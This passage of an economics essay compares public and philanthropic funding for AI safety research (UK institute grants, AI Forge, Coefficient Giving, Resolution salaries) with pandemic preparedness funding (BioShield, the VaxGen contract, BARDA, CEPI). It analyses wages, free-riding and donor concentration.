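Much of what taxpayers spent on a general raise would go to people who already do the work. Companies could also respond by raising their own offers, and the government would be unlikely to outbid packages of around $1 million. If the institute hires someone from a company's safety team, the public gains only the difference in value between their new work and their old work.

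That difference may be large. When Irving left DeepMind, he thought most of the safety research he wanted to do fitted better inside an AI company. He now calls this "a bad take," because companies tend to explore a fairly narrow set of strategies. If he is right, moving a researcher from a company to the institute can be worth paying for even though the number of safety researchers stays the same.

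### The Alignment Project

The institute also funds outside researchers through the Alignment Project, a grant program it launched in July 2025 for research on making AI systems do what people intend. The program received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. According to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, staff shortlisted 101, outside experts reviewed the full proposals, and 60 projects won grants. The fund has grown from £15 million to £27 million, which would average £450,000 per project if the first 60 received all of it.

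One grant went to LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The nonprofit is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, in language people can read. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are applying the theory of incentives and information to the control of AI, including what a system should remember or forget. A team at Stanford is testing a training method whose results should be easier to predict.

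Grants like these probably increase research time more than pay. A university normally sets a professor's salary, and a grant buys some of her time or pays for assistants and computing. The project also recruits from mathematics, economics and cognitive science, which have far more researchers than AI safety, so it can expand the field without bidding up the wages of existing specialists. If a researcher costs £100,000 a year including overheads, £27 million would pay for 270 years of work, or 90 people for three years. Those 90 people would equal 15 percent of Stephen McAleese's count of 600 technical safety researchers worldwide. The actual increase is smaller, because part of the money goes to computing and some grantees already worked on alignment. Society also loses the research the economists and mathematicians would otherwise have done.

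The number of applications suggests that money limits the field more than willingness to work does. More than nine in ten applicants received no funding. Many of their proposals may have been weak, but 41 of the rejected proposals had reached the shortlist. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* states that the company's contribution increased the number of "already-vetted, high-quality projects" that could receive money, so some good projects would otherwise have gone unfunded.

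Running a grants program takes up the time of people who could be testing models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that the institute should avoid becoming a research funder, because its technical staff are its most critical asset and it should not overstretch them. But the institute seems to be moving toward more funding, since it advertised for a *Head of Finance and Business Services* to expand its grants operation.

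### Money from the companies under test

The £27 million is only partly public money. Contributors include British, Canadian and Australian public bodies, several charities, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. OpenAI gave £5.6 million ($7.5 million), about a fifth of the total. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) notes that the project does not publish an amount for each funder, so outsiders can't calculate the taxpayers' share.

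A shared fund makes economic sense for these companies because each may be more willing to pay for research its rivals can use if it sees them paying too. OpenAI adds that independent teams can explore theoretical ideas that don't fit any one company's plans. Still, $7.5 million would pay only seven or eight researchers at frontier companies for a year, so the gift is weak evidence that OpenAI now pays close to the full benefit of such research.

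The institute, which is not a regulator, tests the products of companies that contribute to its grants and relies on those companies for access to their models. A company that disliked a test result could withhold both its contributions and access to its models. Future applicants might also avoid topics that could embarrass a funder, even if nobody asked them to. OpenAI says its money does not influence the selection of projects. OpenAI's grant arrived when the institute already had a pool of reviewed proposals, which limits the company's influence on that round but not on later ones.

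In-kind support may come to matter more than cash. According to Manifund, NVIDIA promised in October 2026 to provide computing power that it valued at $250 million over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents. That is about seven times the size of the Alignment Project. Researchers who plan their work around one company's chips may struggle to do without them when the five years end.

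A compulsory levy on AI companies would avoid some of these problems. No company could free-ride or threaten to stop paying, and the government would choose the projects. The institute would still depend on the companies' goodwill for access to models unless Parliament changed the law.

### AI Forge

The United States has started AI Forge, a program that funds similar research for a different purpose. The National Science Foundation (NSF), DARPA (the Pentagon's advanced research agency), and the government's center for AI standards run it together. NSF's *AI Forge* lists its subjects as interpretability, the control of AI systems, and robustness against attack. According to NSF, officials from more than 15 defense and intelligence bodies met people from frontier AI companies to agree on 15 research challenges, and university teams propose ways to address them.

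In the round that closed to new abstracts in November 2026, awards were about $1.5 million for one year. Awards across the program range from about $750,000 to $3 million or more, according to EverGlade's *DARPA and NSF Launch AI Forge Initiative*. GovSignals' *About AI Forge* counted 129 participating institutions in August 2026 but no active projects, so it is too early to judge results.

An award of $1.5 million could employ six people for a year at a cost of $250,000 each, including overheads. But a doctorate takes about five years, and few good researchers will leave a secure job for a twelve-month post. A university will probably use much of the money to redirect its existing staff or to compete with other universities for the same specialists. This competition could raise wages, as in Goolsbee's study. Longer awards would give universities more reason to train newcomers.

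DARPA (2026) intends AI Forge to complement commercial research by making exploratory research topics less risky to fund, until frontier companies are willing to invest in them. If it works, a small public award could lead to much larger private spending on these topics.

The American government also expects to use the results itself. Defense and intelligence agencies want AI that works reliably and resists manipulation by an enemy, so more of the value returns to the funder than in the Alignment Project. Their needs only partly overlap with the public's interest in preventing a catastrophe. DARPA's *AI Forge* page lists faster adoption of AI by industry and federal agencies as a goal. A method that makes a military system easier to control lowers one risk, but it may also lead commanders to use such systems sooner and for more dangerous tasks.

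## Pandemic preparedness: BARDA and CEPI

Pandemics have happened many times, so governments know far more about what an outbreak costs than about the risks of advanced AI. Protection against outbreaks is still a poor business, because a vaccine has almost no customers until the disease is spreading, and by then it is late to start work. The US government first tried pull funding, promising to buy finished products, and later tried push funding, paying for their development through the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA). The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), an international fund, spreads the cost of new vaccines over many countries.

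### Project BioShield

In the fall of 2001, letters containing anthrax spores sickened 22 people in the United States, five of whom died. Congress later set aside $5.6 billion for Project BioShield, a ten-year program to buy drugs and vaccines against biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear attacks. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Project BioShield*, the government could sign a contract up to eight years before it expected delivery. The contract fixed a quantity and a price, and the government paid only when the product met its requirements and reached the national stockpile.

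Congress approved all the money at the start but released it in stages. A company that signed a contract in 2004 therefore did not have to rely on a later Congress for the funds. Congress could still take money back, but by 2007 it had withdrawn only $25 million.

The Congressional Research Service distinguishes market risk, the possibility that nobody buys a finished product, from development risk, the possibility that the product fails before it is finished. BioShield reduced the market risk but left companies with all of the development risk. That risk is large for vaccines, which can take 15 years and cost $500 million to $1.2 billion to develop.

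### The VaxGen contract

The first and largest BioShield contract went to VaxGen, a biotechnology company whose staff never exceeded 120. In November 2004 the Department of Health and Human Services agreed to pay it $877.5 million for 75 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine. The existing vaccine required six doses over 18 months, and health officials wanted one that required at most three.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, investigated what went wrong. According to GAO's *Project Bioshield* (2007), VaxGen had to deliver the first 25 million doses within two years, even though it was at least a year from finishing the trials that would determine the right dose. Industry experts called the schedule nearly impossible for any company.

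The two sides also had very different views of the odds. The last column of the table multiplies each estimate by the contract price.

| Source of the estimate | Chance of success | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|
| Government officials | 80–90% | $702–790 million |
| Industry experts, for a vaccine at that stage | 30% | $263 million |
| VaxGen official | 10–15% | $88–132 million |

At VaxGen's own odds, the expected payment would not have covered even a cheap vaccine program. Its officials told GAO they had counted on the government to be flexible about deadlines. A company with few assets can also take a risk that a larger one would refuse, because its investors lose only what they put in. Fierce Biotech's *U.S. cancels VaxGen's $877M vaccine contract* describes a general problem with BioShield, which attracted small companies like VaxGen instead of the large drug makers the government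 had hoped for.

The trouble came from the vaccine's stability, its ability to stay potent in storage. A large company might have put a whole department on the problem, but VaxGen could spare only a few scientists, and key employees left during the contract. The purchase contract paid nothing before delivery, so it gave VaxGen no money to keep them or hire others. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) was funding some development under separate contracts, but it canceled several later stages of that work to pay for earlier ones that VaxGen was struggling to finish. NIH officials say they offered to pay for outside experts and VaxGen declined. VaxGen says NIH refused to pay for the work an expert panel had recommended.

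The company also did not know exactly what it had to produce, because regulators had not yet decided what evidence they would require before allowing an unlicensed vaccine in an emergency. They published their final guidance only in July 2007. The contract therefore lacked the clear specification that pull funding depends on.

The government extended the deadlines by two years in May 2006. That November, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) stopped VaxGen's next trial because the company's data did not show that the vaccine was stable enough. The government canceled the contract in December. Its terms had protected taxpayers from paying $877.5 million for a vaccine that did not work, but five years after the attacks the country still had no new vaccine.

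### The price of carrying the risk

A larger promise might have attracted stronger companies. Suppose developing a vaccine costs C at the start and succeeds with probability p. The government pays after t years, and investors could earn a return of r elsewhere. They break even only if the payment for a successful vaccine, on top of manufacturing costs, is at least

R = C · (1 + r)^t / p.

If a project costs $300 million up front, has a 30 percent chance of success and pays out after five years, the payment for success has to be about $1.6 billion to give an expected return of 10 percent a year.

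If the government paid for development itself, it would need to fund an average of 3.3 attempts for each success, at a total cost of $1 billion. Five years of borrowing at 4 percent would raise that to about $1.2 billion. Push funding is cheaper in this example because the government borrows at a lower rate than the return private investors require.

But a company that spends public money has less reason to abandon a bad vaccine, and officials may choose the wrong company. If these problems lowered the chance of success from 30 to 23 percent, there would be no saving.

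### How BARDA changed the design

Congress passed the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act in the same month that the VaxGen contract ended. The act let the government pay up to half the value of a BioShield contract at agreed milestones before delivery, or as much as $439 million on a contract the size of VaxGen's. It also created BARDA to fund advanced development, the large trials and factory work needed to turn a promising laboratory result into a product the government can buy.

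Pull funding now follows push funding. NIH pays for basic research and early trials, and BARDA then funds the most promising candidates. BioShield can buy the first supplies, and the Strategic National Stockpile replaces them when they expire. A company that completes this process has received public money at several stages, so it can hire and keep specialists before it has anything to sell.

By March 2026, BARDA-supported products had received 110 FDA approvals, licenses and clearances, according to ASPR's *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise Multiyear Budget* (2026). ASPR, the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response, is the part of the health department that contains BARDA. The count shows that products BARDA supports do reach approval, but not how many of them would have existed without it.

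At least one of the original promises succeeded. By June 2007, BioShield had awarded $2.3 billion in contracts, about $2 billion of it for products that needed more development. None of those products had reached the stockpile by then. One was a safer smallpox vaccine, which the government had ordered from Bavarian Nordic for $500 million as protection against terrorists. The company eventually delivered the vaccine, now called JYNNEOS, and the United States used doses of it in the natural outbreak of mpox, a related disease, in 2022.

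### Panic and neglect

People who work on preparedness often complain of a cycle of panic and neglect, in which governments spend heavily after an outbreak and lose interest until the next one. The start of BioShield fits this pattern. After the anthrax letters, Congress provided large sums for research in addition to the $5.6 billion for purchases, and the 2006 federal budget included $1.8 billion for biodefense work at NIH, according to GAO's *Anthrax*.

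Reiling (2026), writing for the Global Health Technologies Coalition, an advocacy group, finds that BARDA's funding for emerging diseases has come mainly from emergency bills after Ebola, Zika and Covid. BARDA and outside partners estimate that a proper program for these diseases needs $775 million. ASPR's 2026 operating plan reserves $10 million for "Disease X," the usual name for a disease not yet identified. BARDA can spend other parts of its budget on emerging diseases, but it has no steady $775 million fund for them.

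BioShield's regular budget has been less cyclical. The program averaged $557 million a year in its first decade. Prices have risen by about half since 2008, so that would be roughly $850 million today, the amount Congress provided for 2026. BARDA's own budget line grew slightly, from $1,015 million in 2025 to $1,050 million in 2026. The regular budget has not collapsed since Covid, and the large swings come from the emergency money added to it.

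Emergency money tends to pay for protection against the last outbreak. The United States has licensed vaccines and treatments only for the Zaire species of Ebola, which caused the West African epidemic of 2014 to 2016. In 2026 a different species, Bundibugyo, spread through the Democratic Republic of the Congo. By September 13 it had caused more than 7,200 confirmed cases and 3,500 deaths, and there was still no licensed vaccine for it, according to CEPI's *New research set to strengthen epidemic intelligence and modelling* (2026). Under ASPR's July plan, BARDA would start work on Bundibugyo products "as needed during responses to the ongoing outbreak," when each month of delay means more deaths.

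Lapsed authorization and missed deadlines show neglect more clearly than the budget does. The authorization for the 2006 act lapsed at the end of 2023, and parts of the act remain in force through temporary extensions. Congress also requires a five-year budget plan for medical countermeasures by March 15 of each year, but the plan published in July 2026 was the first since March 2024.

In 2022, Congress ordered the White House to set up an office for pandemic policy, which grew to more than 20 people. Six remained when the Trump administration took over, and all had left by the end of June 2025, according to Think Global Health's *White House Empties Office for U.S. Pandemic Policy*. Nikki Romanik, who wrote the article, helped lead the office and is not a neutral judge of its value, but the departures are a matter of fact.

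### What counts as BARDA's budget

Published figures for BARDA's budget differ by a factor of two because some include only the agency's own line, while others add BioShield and the pandemic influenza program. The table, in millions of dollars, combines figures from ASPR's *FY 2027 President's Budget Request*.

| Budget line | 2025 | 2026, enacted | 2027, requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| BARDA's own line | 1,015 | 1,050 | 654 |
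| Project BioShield | 825 | 850 | 725 |
| Pandemic influenza | 308 | 308 | 308 |
| All three | 2,148 | 2,208 | 1,687 |

The request would reduce BARDA's own line by $396 million, or 38 percent. About $105 million of that reduction is money for staff and related expenses that would move to a new line covering all of ASPR. Excluding that transfer, BARDA's own line would fall by about $291 million, or 28 percent, and all three lines together would fall by 19 percent.

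The July 2026 plan puts BARDA's needs far higher, at $13.7 billion in 2027, $8.5 billion in 2028 and $11 billion in 2029, or $33.2 billion in all. These figures use the broad definition, since the plan's amount for 2025 equals the three lines added together. The plan lists only $1,783 million for 2026 because it shows the president's request instead of the $2,208 million that Congress provided.

The agencies think BARDA needs an average of $11.1 billion a year, about five times its 2026 budget when both are measured on the same basis. Comparing that figure with the $1,050 million line would wrongly put the need at more than ten times the budget. If Congress repeats the 2026 budget, the shortfall over three years is $26.6 billion, slightly less than the $27.9 billion in the plan.

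Officials based the $33.2 billion estimate on professional judgment, without considering what else the government might want to buy. It is not a request for money. For 2027, the president asked for about an eighth of what BARDA needs according to the plan.

Still, the benefits could justify a budget of that size. Shulman and Thornley use a $16 trillion loss to the United States from a pandemic as bad as Covid and a 1 percent chance of one each year, which implies an average loss of $160 billion a year. The extra $8.9 billion a year would pay for itself if it reduced that loss by about 5.5 percent, even if it did nothing about smaller outbreaks or deliberate attacks. A vaccine that arrived a few months earlier could plausibly do so, but nobody knows whether these projects would deliver one.

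The 2027 request also changes what the government buys, adding $317 million to the Pandemic Preparedness and Biodefense line, mainly to bring production of drug ingredients and other medical supplies to the United States. One reason may be that more reliable supplies of antibiotics would benefit hospitals and patients every year, and voters can see a new factory, while a vaccine for a disease that may never spread has neither advantage.

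### Why countries share the cost

CEPI began in 2017 and pools money from more than 30 governments, as well as charitable foundations and companies. It funds vaccine developers in advance, much as BARDA does, and also supports laboratories, factories and regulators. It contributed to the first licensed vaccine for chikungunya, a disease spread by mosquitoes, and to seven licensed Covid vaccines. Vaccines for Lassa fever, Nipah virus and two other diseases are in clinical trials with its support, according to KFF's *The Trump Administration’s Foreign Aid Review* (2026).

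A new vaccine can protect people everywhere, including in countries that paid nothing, so each government has a reason to free-ride. Suppose every dollar given to CEPI prevents k dollars of losses worldwide, and a country would bear the fraction s of those losses. Paying is in the country's own interest, even if nobody else changes what they pay, only when

s · k > 1.

If each dollar given buys $10 worth of protection worldwide, a country with 1 percent of the losses gets back 10 cents for each dollar it gives, so it would do better to keep the money. But if 100 such countries agree to give a dollar each, they each get $10 worth of protection. A country with a quarter of the losses gets back $2.50 for each dollar it gives, so it gains by contributing even if no other country does.

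CEPI cites an estimate that future pandemics could cost the world more than $700 billion a year on average. Its plan for 2027 to 2031 would cost $3.6 billion, or $720 million a year. The plan would be worth its cost if it reduced those losses by about 0.1%.

The United States has about a quarter of the world economy but has provided only about 6 percent of the money CEPI has received. This small share is weak evidence of free-riding, because BARDA's budget under the broad definition is three times the yearly cost of CEPI's whole plan. Some of that budget goes to chemical and nuclear threats, but other countries can benefit from the vaccines it funds. Through BARDA, the United States can choose which diseases come first and secure early supplies for Americans, and it gives up some of that control when it pays through CEPI.

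Contributors to CEPI can also get benefits that others do not. When Singapore made its latest pledge, its health minister said that working with CEPI had strengthened the country's research, manufacturing and regulation (CEPI, 2026). CEPI also claims to have paid American vaccine developers far more than it has received from the US government. Such benefits make a contribution easier to defend at home, but they can also draw money toward the countries with the strongest drug industries instead of the best projects.

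### Pledges to CEPI

Governments did not fully fund CEPI's program even during a pandemic. In March 2022, two years into Covid, CEPI and the British government held a summit to fund a five-year, $3.5 billion plan. Thirteen countries and two foundations pledged $1.54 billion, or 44 percent, according to *Steps Taken, a Leap Required*. More than half of that came from Japan ($300 million), the Gates Foundation and Wellcome ($300 million combined), and Britain ($211 million). Devex reported that several countries' pledges covered less than the full five years.

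For the 2027 to 2031 plan, CEPI had secured $1.1 billion by February 2026 and was seeking the other $2.5 billion. Ravelo (2026), in *CEPI seeks $2.5B to address health threats, including AI-enabled risks*, explains that the first sum consisted of earlier money from foundations for existing vaccine programs and early pledges from Germany. Several more funders have since come forward:

| Funder | Pledge in 2026 | Amount per resident |
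|---|---|---|
| Norway | $106 million | about $19 |
| United Kingdom | up to $134 million | about $2 |
| Singapore | $12 million | about $2 |
| European Union | €73.7 million for 2026 and 2027 | about €0.16 |
| Ethiopia | no amount given | – |

Half of the European Union's money is for 2026, before the new plan begins. Without that half, the pledges in the table total about $300 million, or 12 percent of the $2.5 billion. EU members can also pay separately, and CEPI may have other pledges that are not in the table. CEPI gave no running total in September, when it announced the Norwegian, British and Ethiopian contributions (CEPI 2026).

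Norway's pledge is almost ten times as large per person as Britain's or Singapore's, although a pandemic would not cost Norwegians ten times as much. Contributions seem to depend more on a country's wealth and its attitude to foreign aid than on its share of the benefits. That leaves CEPI vulnerable if a few generous donors change their minds.

The United States gave CEPI $100 million in 2024. The Trump administration has since provided no regular funding, although Congress has continued to appropriate money for it, according to KFF. After the Bundibugyo outbreak began, the United States pledged $50 million to CEPI's appeal for research on the virus. This funding pattern follows the cycle of panic and neglect. The pledge may help end the current epidemic, but it can't make up for the years in which CEPI could have tested a vaccine beforehand.

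### How the Pandemic Fund differs

The Pandemic Fund, which the World Bank has hosted since 2022, helps low- and middle-income countries detect and contain outbreaks. Its grants pay for disease surveillance, laboratories and trained health workers. Like CEPI, it depends on voluntary contributions, but CEPI funds a different public good, the development of vaccines.

Developers have to invent a vaccine only once. If nine projects fail and the tenth works, everyone can use the tenth, so it makes sense for countries to pool their money and back the best candidates wherever they are. Surveillance, by contrast, is limited by the country with the weakest laboratories, because a new virus can spread from there unnoticed even if laboratories in Norway are excellent.

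The country that receives a surveillance grant also keeps more of the benefit. A laboratory technician who could identify a new virus spends most of her time on measles, cholera and other familiar diseases, so her work is valuable to her own government every year. The government therefore has a reason to pay part of her salary and to keep her on when the grant ends. A scientist working on a vaccine for Nipah virus produces much less for the country that employs her unless Nipah spreads.

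### Jobs paid from emergency money

Most of the workers BARDA pays for are not civil servants. Staff and related costs are $105 million, a tenth of BARDA's own budget line, and most of the rest goes to companies and laboratories. If half of the requested $291 million cut came out of wages, the cut would eliminate about 970 jobs at $150,000 per worker.

A scientist who loses one of these jobs can often find another in the drug industry, because a company that makes cancer drugs needs many of the same skills. Vaccine developers therefore have to pay the market rate. As with AI researchers, underpricing probably leads to missing jobs more than to low salaries. But once a team has broken up, money alone can't restore it quickly. At VaxGen, losing a few people who understood the vaccine made its technical problems harder to solve.

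A health department cannot bill anyone for the infections its workers prevent, whereas a hospital can bill for a nurse's work. Health departments generally pay less than the hospitals and companies that compete with them for nurses, data analysts and laboratory scientists. They may also have some monopsony power over workers whose main skill is tracing outbreaks, because a city usually has only one health department.

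Emergency funding makes it harder for health departments to compete for staff. The money has an end date, so the natural way to spend it is on temporary posts. Suppose a hospital offers a nurse a permanent job at $90,000 a year and a health department offers her a two-year post. If she expects to spend three months looking for work afterward, the department has to pay $101,250 a year to match her hospital earnings over those 27 months, whereas a permanent post would cost it only $90,000 a year. Its pay scale may not allow the higher salary. Training adds to the expense, because six months of it takes up a quarter of a two-year post but only a twentieth of a ten-year one.

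The 2027 request would also end some regular funding, including $240 million in agreements that help hospitals prepare for emergencies and money for the Medical Reserve Corps. The corps has more than 260,000 volunteers who help their communities with public health and emergencies. It is an extreme case of labor donation, since the volunteers are willing to work without pay, but someone still has to recruit, train and organize them. Its federal budget is $6.24 million a year, or $24 per volunteer. If each volunteer gave one eight-hour day a year, and the work was worth $30 an hour, the public would receive $62 million worth of labor.

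A few jobs can matter a great deal if the people in them direct other spending. Twenty staff in the White House pandemic office would cost about $5 million a year at $250,000 each, including overheads. One of their tasks was to map all federal investment in medical countermeasures and find the gaps. If that made BARDA's $2.2 billion even a quarter of 1 percent more effective, it would cover their cost. But no agency other than the White House has much reason to pay for such work, because the savings appear in other agencies' budgets.

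### Money badly spent

More funding will not necessarily make anyone safer. The strongest evidence for this is GAO's finding, after the VaxGen failure, that the health department had not formally reviewed what went wrong and might repeat its mistakes.

GAO also found waste in the stockpile of the older anthrax vaccine, BioThrax. Doses worth more than $12 million had already expired, and the government was on track to lose over $100 million a year as the rest expired. The military vaccinates large numbers of troops with the same vaccine. If the health and defense departments had shared one stock and used the oldest doses first, troops could have received many of these doses in time. Officials had discussed the idea in 2004, but the departments had separate budgets and different legal arrangements to protect the manufacturer from lawsuits.

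Stockpiled vaccine doses protect people for as long as they remain usable, so doses that expire unused are not always a waste, just as a year of fire insurance is not wasted when the house doesn't burn down. The complaint about BioThrax is that the government could have bought the same protection for less.

Critics have also objected to the price of BioThrax. BioShield paid $24.27 per dose, compared with the $11.70 it had promised VaxGen, even though BioThrax was already licensed and its maker carried no development risk. The comparison is a little unfair because VaxGen never delivered a dose at its price. But the maker of the only licensed vaccine had strong bargaining power, and some of the money probably went to higher profits instead of more protection.

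Prashant Yadav, an expert on medical supplies at the Council on Foreign Relations, criticized the July 2026 estimate for lacking a cohesive plan. In CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump*, he argues that responsibility is spread over too many agencies for the government to set clear priorities. The lack of priorities matters most if Congress provides only part of the money, because a list of needs drawn up without a budget limit does not show what to drop first.

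Some of these problems are reasons to spend more on staff. The $877.5 million VaxGen contract went ahead partly because officials had no objective way to judge how far the vaccine had progressed. A few experienced vaccine developers working for the government might have prevented that mistake. Sharing the anthrax vaccine stock with the military would also have taken staff time, but that time would have cost a tiny fraction of the $100 million a year at risk.

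The speed of any increase also matters. Under the July estimate, BARDA's budget would rise from $2.2 billion in 2026 to $13.7 billion in 2027, then fall to $8.5 billion in 2028. The country can't train six times as many vaccine specialists in a year, so companies would compete for the existing ones, and much of the money would go toward higher pay, as it did in Goolsbee's study of federal research spending. Many new hires would then face layoffs in 2028. A budget that grew by 30 percent a year would pass $8 billion in five years and give universities and companies time to train people for jobs likely to last.

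## AI safety's dependence on a few donors

Vaccine developers can get money from BARDA, but governments spend far less on AI safety research. Outside the frontier AI companies, most of the money comes from philanthropists. The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which expects to commit more than $1 billion to the field in 2026, about eleven times the yearly budget of the UK AI Security Institute.

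Most of Coefficient's money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. In the first section's example, a donor who includes the benefits to strangers counts the whole $34 million, not just ten cents. In an interview (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*), Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, described safety infrastructure as a public good that philanthropy can fund before governments are ready to regulate.

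Donors can free-ride on one another too. If Coefficient is likely to pay for a good project anyway, a smaller donor achieves little by paying first. A field that starts with one very large donor can therefore depend on it for years.

### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

Open Philanthropy began funding work on AI risk about a decade ago, when most donors found the subject strange, and became the field's largest funder. The FTX Future Fund, financed by Sam Bankman-Fried and other leaders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, became a serious rival in February 2022. It planned to give away at least $100 million that year and possibly up to $1 billion. By September it had committed about $160 million to work on AI, pandemics and other long-term concerns.

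FTX went bankrupt in November 2022 after it could not pay customers who tried to withdraw their deposits. The staff of the FTX Future Fund resigned and warned that the fund would probably be unable to honor many of its grants. Some recipients had already left jobs or started organizations because of its promises. Nobody has published a reliable count of them, though guesses run into the hundreds. The bankruptcy estate later tried to recover some of the money the fund had already paid to recipients.

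Open Philanthropy invited grantees who had lost their FTX funding to apply to it for money, but it also raised its standard for new grants. The FTX fund had drawn more people into the field than the remaining donors could support, so some projects that would have won a grant a year earlier no longer did.

Researchers with push funding are paid even if their project fails, but they can still lose their income if their funder collapses. Suppose a researcher has a two-year grant of $150,000 a year. If the money stops after six months and she needs another six months to find work, she loses $75,000 that year. A 10 percent chance of this costs her $7,500 on average, so an extra 5 percent in pay would make up for it. Few applicants in 2022 probably asked for this premium, because few people suspected that FTX was insolvent.

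### Who pays now

Coefficient Giving's AI safety funding has grown about sixfold in two years, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). In the table, "fieldbuilding" means training, events and other ways of bringing people into the field.

| Year | Technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding | Biosecurity |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million | $30 million |
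| 2025 | $351 million | $65 million |
| 2026 | over $1 billion expected | over $150 million by September |

The biosecurity grants have grown almost as fast, but under the broad definition they are equal to only about 7 percent of BARDA's 2026 budget. Vaccine scientists have many other possible employers, so Coefficient has much less influence over jobs in biosecurity than in AI safety.

Even in AI safety, its share of the money is falling because other funders are growing faster. The table below shows what the main funders give, in millions of dollars, according to November 2026 figures from Manifund, which runs a platform for funding projects.

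| Funder | 2025 | 2026, expected |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | – | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Seven smaller funders | 32 | 138 |
| Total | 566 | 1,852 |
| Coefficient's share | 72% | 54% |

The OpenAI Foundation is a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. Longview mostly advises wealthy donors on where to give. The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and, since 2026, from Moskovitz.

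Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl index, which adds up the squares of the shares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ².

Dividing 1 by H gives the number of equally large funders that would produce the same concentration. That number is 1.8 for 2025 and 3.0 for 2026.

These figures are rough because some money appears twice. For example, Coefficient supports BlueDot Impact, a training organization that also makes grants. Moskovitz also provides $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's latest main round, so the field depends on him more than Coefficient's share suggests. But Tuna told Stanford PACS (2026) that more than $200 million of Coefficient's 2025 giving came from other donors. That was about a fifth of its total for all causes, which Berger (2026) put at over $1 billion in *2025 Letter from the CEO*.

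Manifund's figure of $409 million for 2025 combines two of Coefficient's funds, so it is larger than the $351 million that Coefficient reports for its AI safety work. With the smaller figure, Coefficient's share in 2025 would be 69 percent.

Most of the amounts for 2026 are plans or estimates. The OpenAI Foundation had not published a list of its AI grants by November, and its program also covers biological threats, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people. Without the foundation's $250 million, Coefficient's expected share for 2026 is 62 percent. Its share has probably fallen, but perhaps by closer to 7 percentage points than 18.

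### How one funder shapes the jobs

A job at a safety nonprofit usually exists because a grantmaker thought the project was worth funding. Hazell (2026) estimated in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* that only 30 to 60 people in the world make these grants. If together they allocated all of the $1.85 billion in Manifund's table, each would be responsible for an average of $31 million to $62 million a year. At $500,000 per researcher, including computing and overheads, that would fund roughly 60 to 120 jobs per grantmaker.

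Coefficient finds most of its grants through its own research instead of through applications, according to Manifund. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. This saves time, but it means two people can decide whether a line of research has any jobs.

Small projects can lose funding even while total funding grows. The Long-Term Future Fund used to give individuals and new organizations 100 to 200 grants a year, worth $5 million to $6 million in total. In 2025 it made only 20, worth $1.2 million, and in August 2026 it closed. BlueDot has filled much of this gap. By November it had made more than 1,200 grants worth about $9 million, almost all of them in 2026.

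The length of a grant limits how much job security an employer can offer. Coefficient's recent grants include more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that might resist oversight, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI. If each grant lasts L years and the chance of renewal is q, an organization with no other income can expect to survive for

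L / (1 − q)

years. With two-year grants and an 80 percent chance of renewal, that is ten years. If the chance is 60 percent, it is only five.

A second funder could greatly extend an organization's expected life. Suppose the second funder also has an 80 percent chance of approving each renewal, decides independently, and could keep the organization open by itself. The organization then closes only if both refuse, which has a 4 percent chance at each renewal, and its expected life rises to 50 years. Few large grantees have a second funder that could support them alone. Redwood's grant is worth about $35 million a year, more than half of what the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended for all 115 grants in its main 2026 round.

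An organization that cannot replace its main grant has little bargaining power with its funder, so it may drop a project the funder dislikes or never propose it. Its engineers have more bargaining power because they can leave for a frontier company. Concentrated funding therefore probably affects which research gets done more than it affects what engineers earn. It may hold down pay for people with fewer outside options, such as organizers of training programs, but nobody seems to have published the wage data needed to check.

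Coefficient also encourages its strongest grantees to ask for larger budgets, including money "for higher salaries to compete for top talent," whereas the employer in the monopsony model pays no more than it has to.

### What Resolution pays

Geoffrey Irving's new nonprofit, Resolution, is a good test of whether donors can now compete with company pay. It works on aligning AI systems far more capable than people. Its only initial funder is Coefficient, which gave it $160 million, Coefficient's largest AI safety grant so far. Resolution says $108 million of this is a base grant and the other $52 million depends on its hiring and need for computing power.

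Resolution's *Research Scientist, Philosophy Program* lists salaries for researchers in its Berkeley office. *The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board* lists the same salaries for research engineers and lower ones for remote work.

| Level | In person | Remote engineer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | $236,000 | $141,000 |
| 4 | $346,000 | $208,000 |
| 5 | $451,000 | $270,000 |
| 6 | $670,000 | $402,000 |
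| 7 | $930,000 | $738,000 |

Strong researchers who can run their own projects typically join at level 3 or 4, and those who lead a larger area join at level 5. For comparison, Anthropic advertised $350,000 to $500,000 for alignment research in March 2026, and OpenAI offers $295,000 to $500,000 plus equity for an alignment post. The level 4 salary is just below the bottom of Anthropic's range, and the level 5 salary is in the upper half of both companies' ranges.

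Donors have therefore closed most of the gap in base salary for experienced researchers, but not the gap in total pay. Resolution says it "won't match frontier-lab equity." If most researchers at frontier companies earn around $1 million in total, as Epoch AI estimates, a level 5 researcher at Resolution gives up more than half of what she could earn.

The pay gap with government has reversed. Even level 3 pays about a fifth more than the UK AI Security Institute's top technical offer of £145,000 (roughly $194,000). Resolution's founding team includes members of the institute's alignment team, according to its launch announcement. Some of Coefficient's money therefore goes to paying people more to continue work they were already doing for the British public, though they may get more done with a larger budget.

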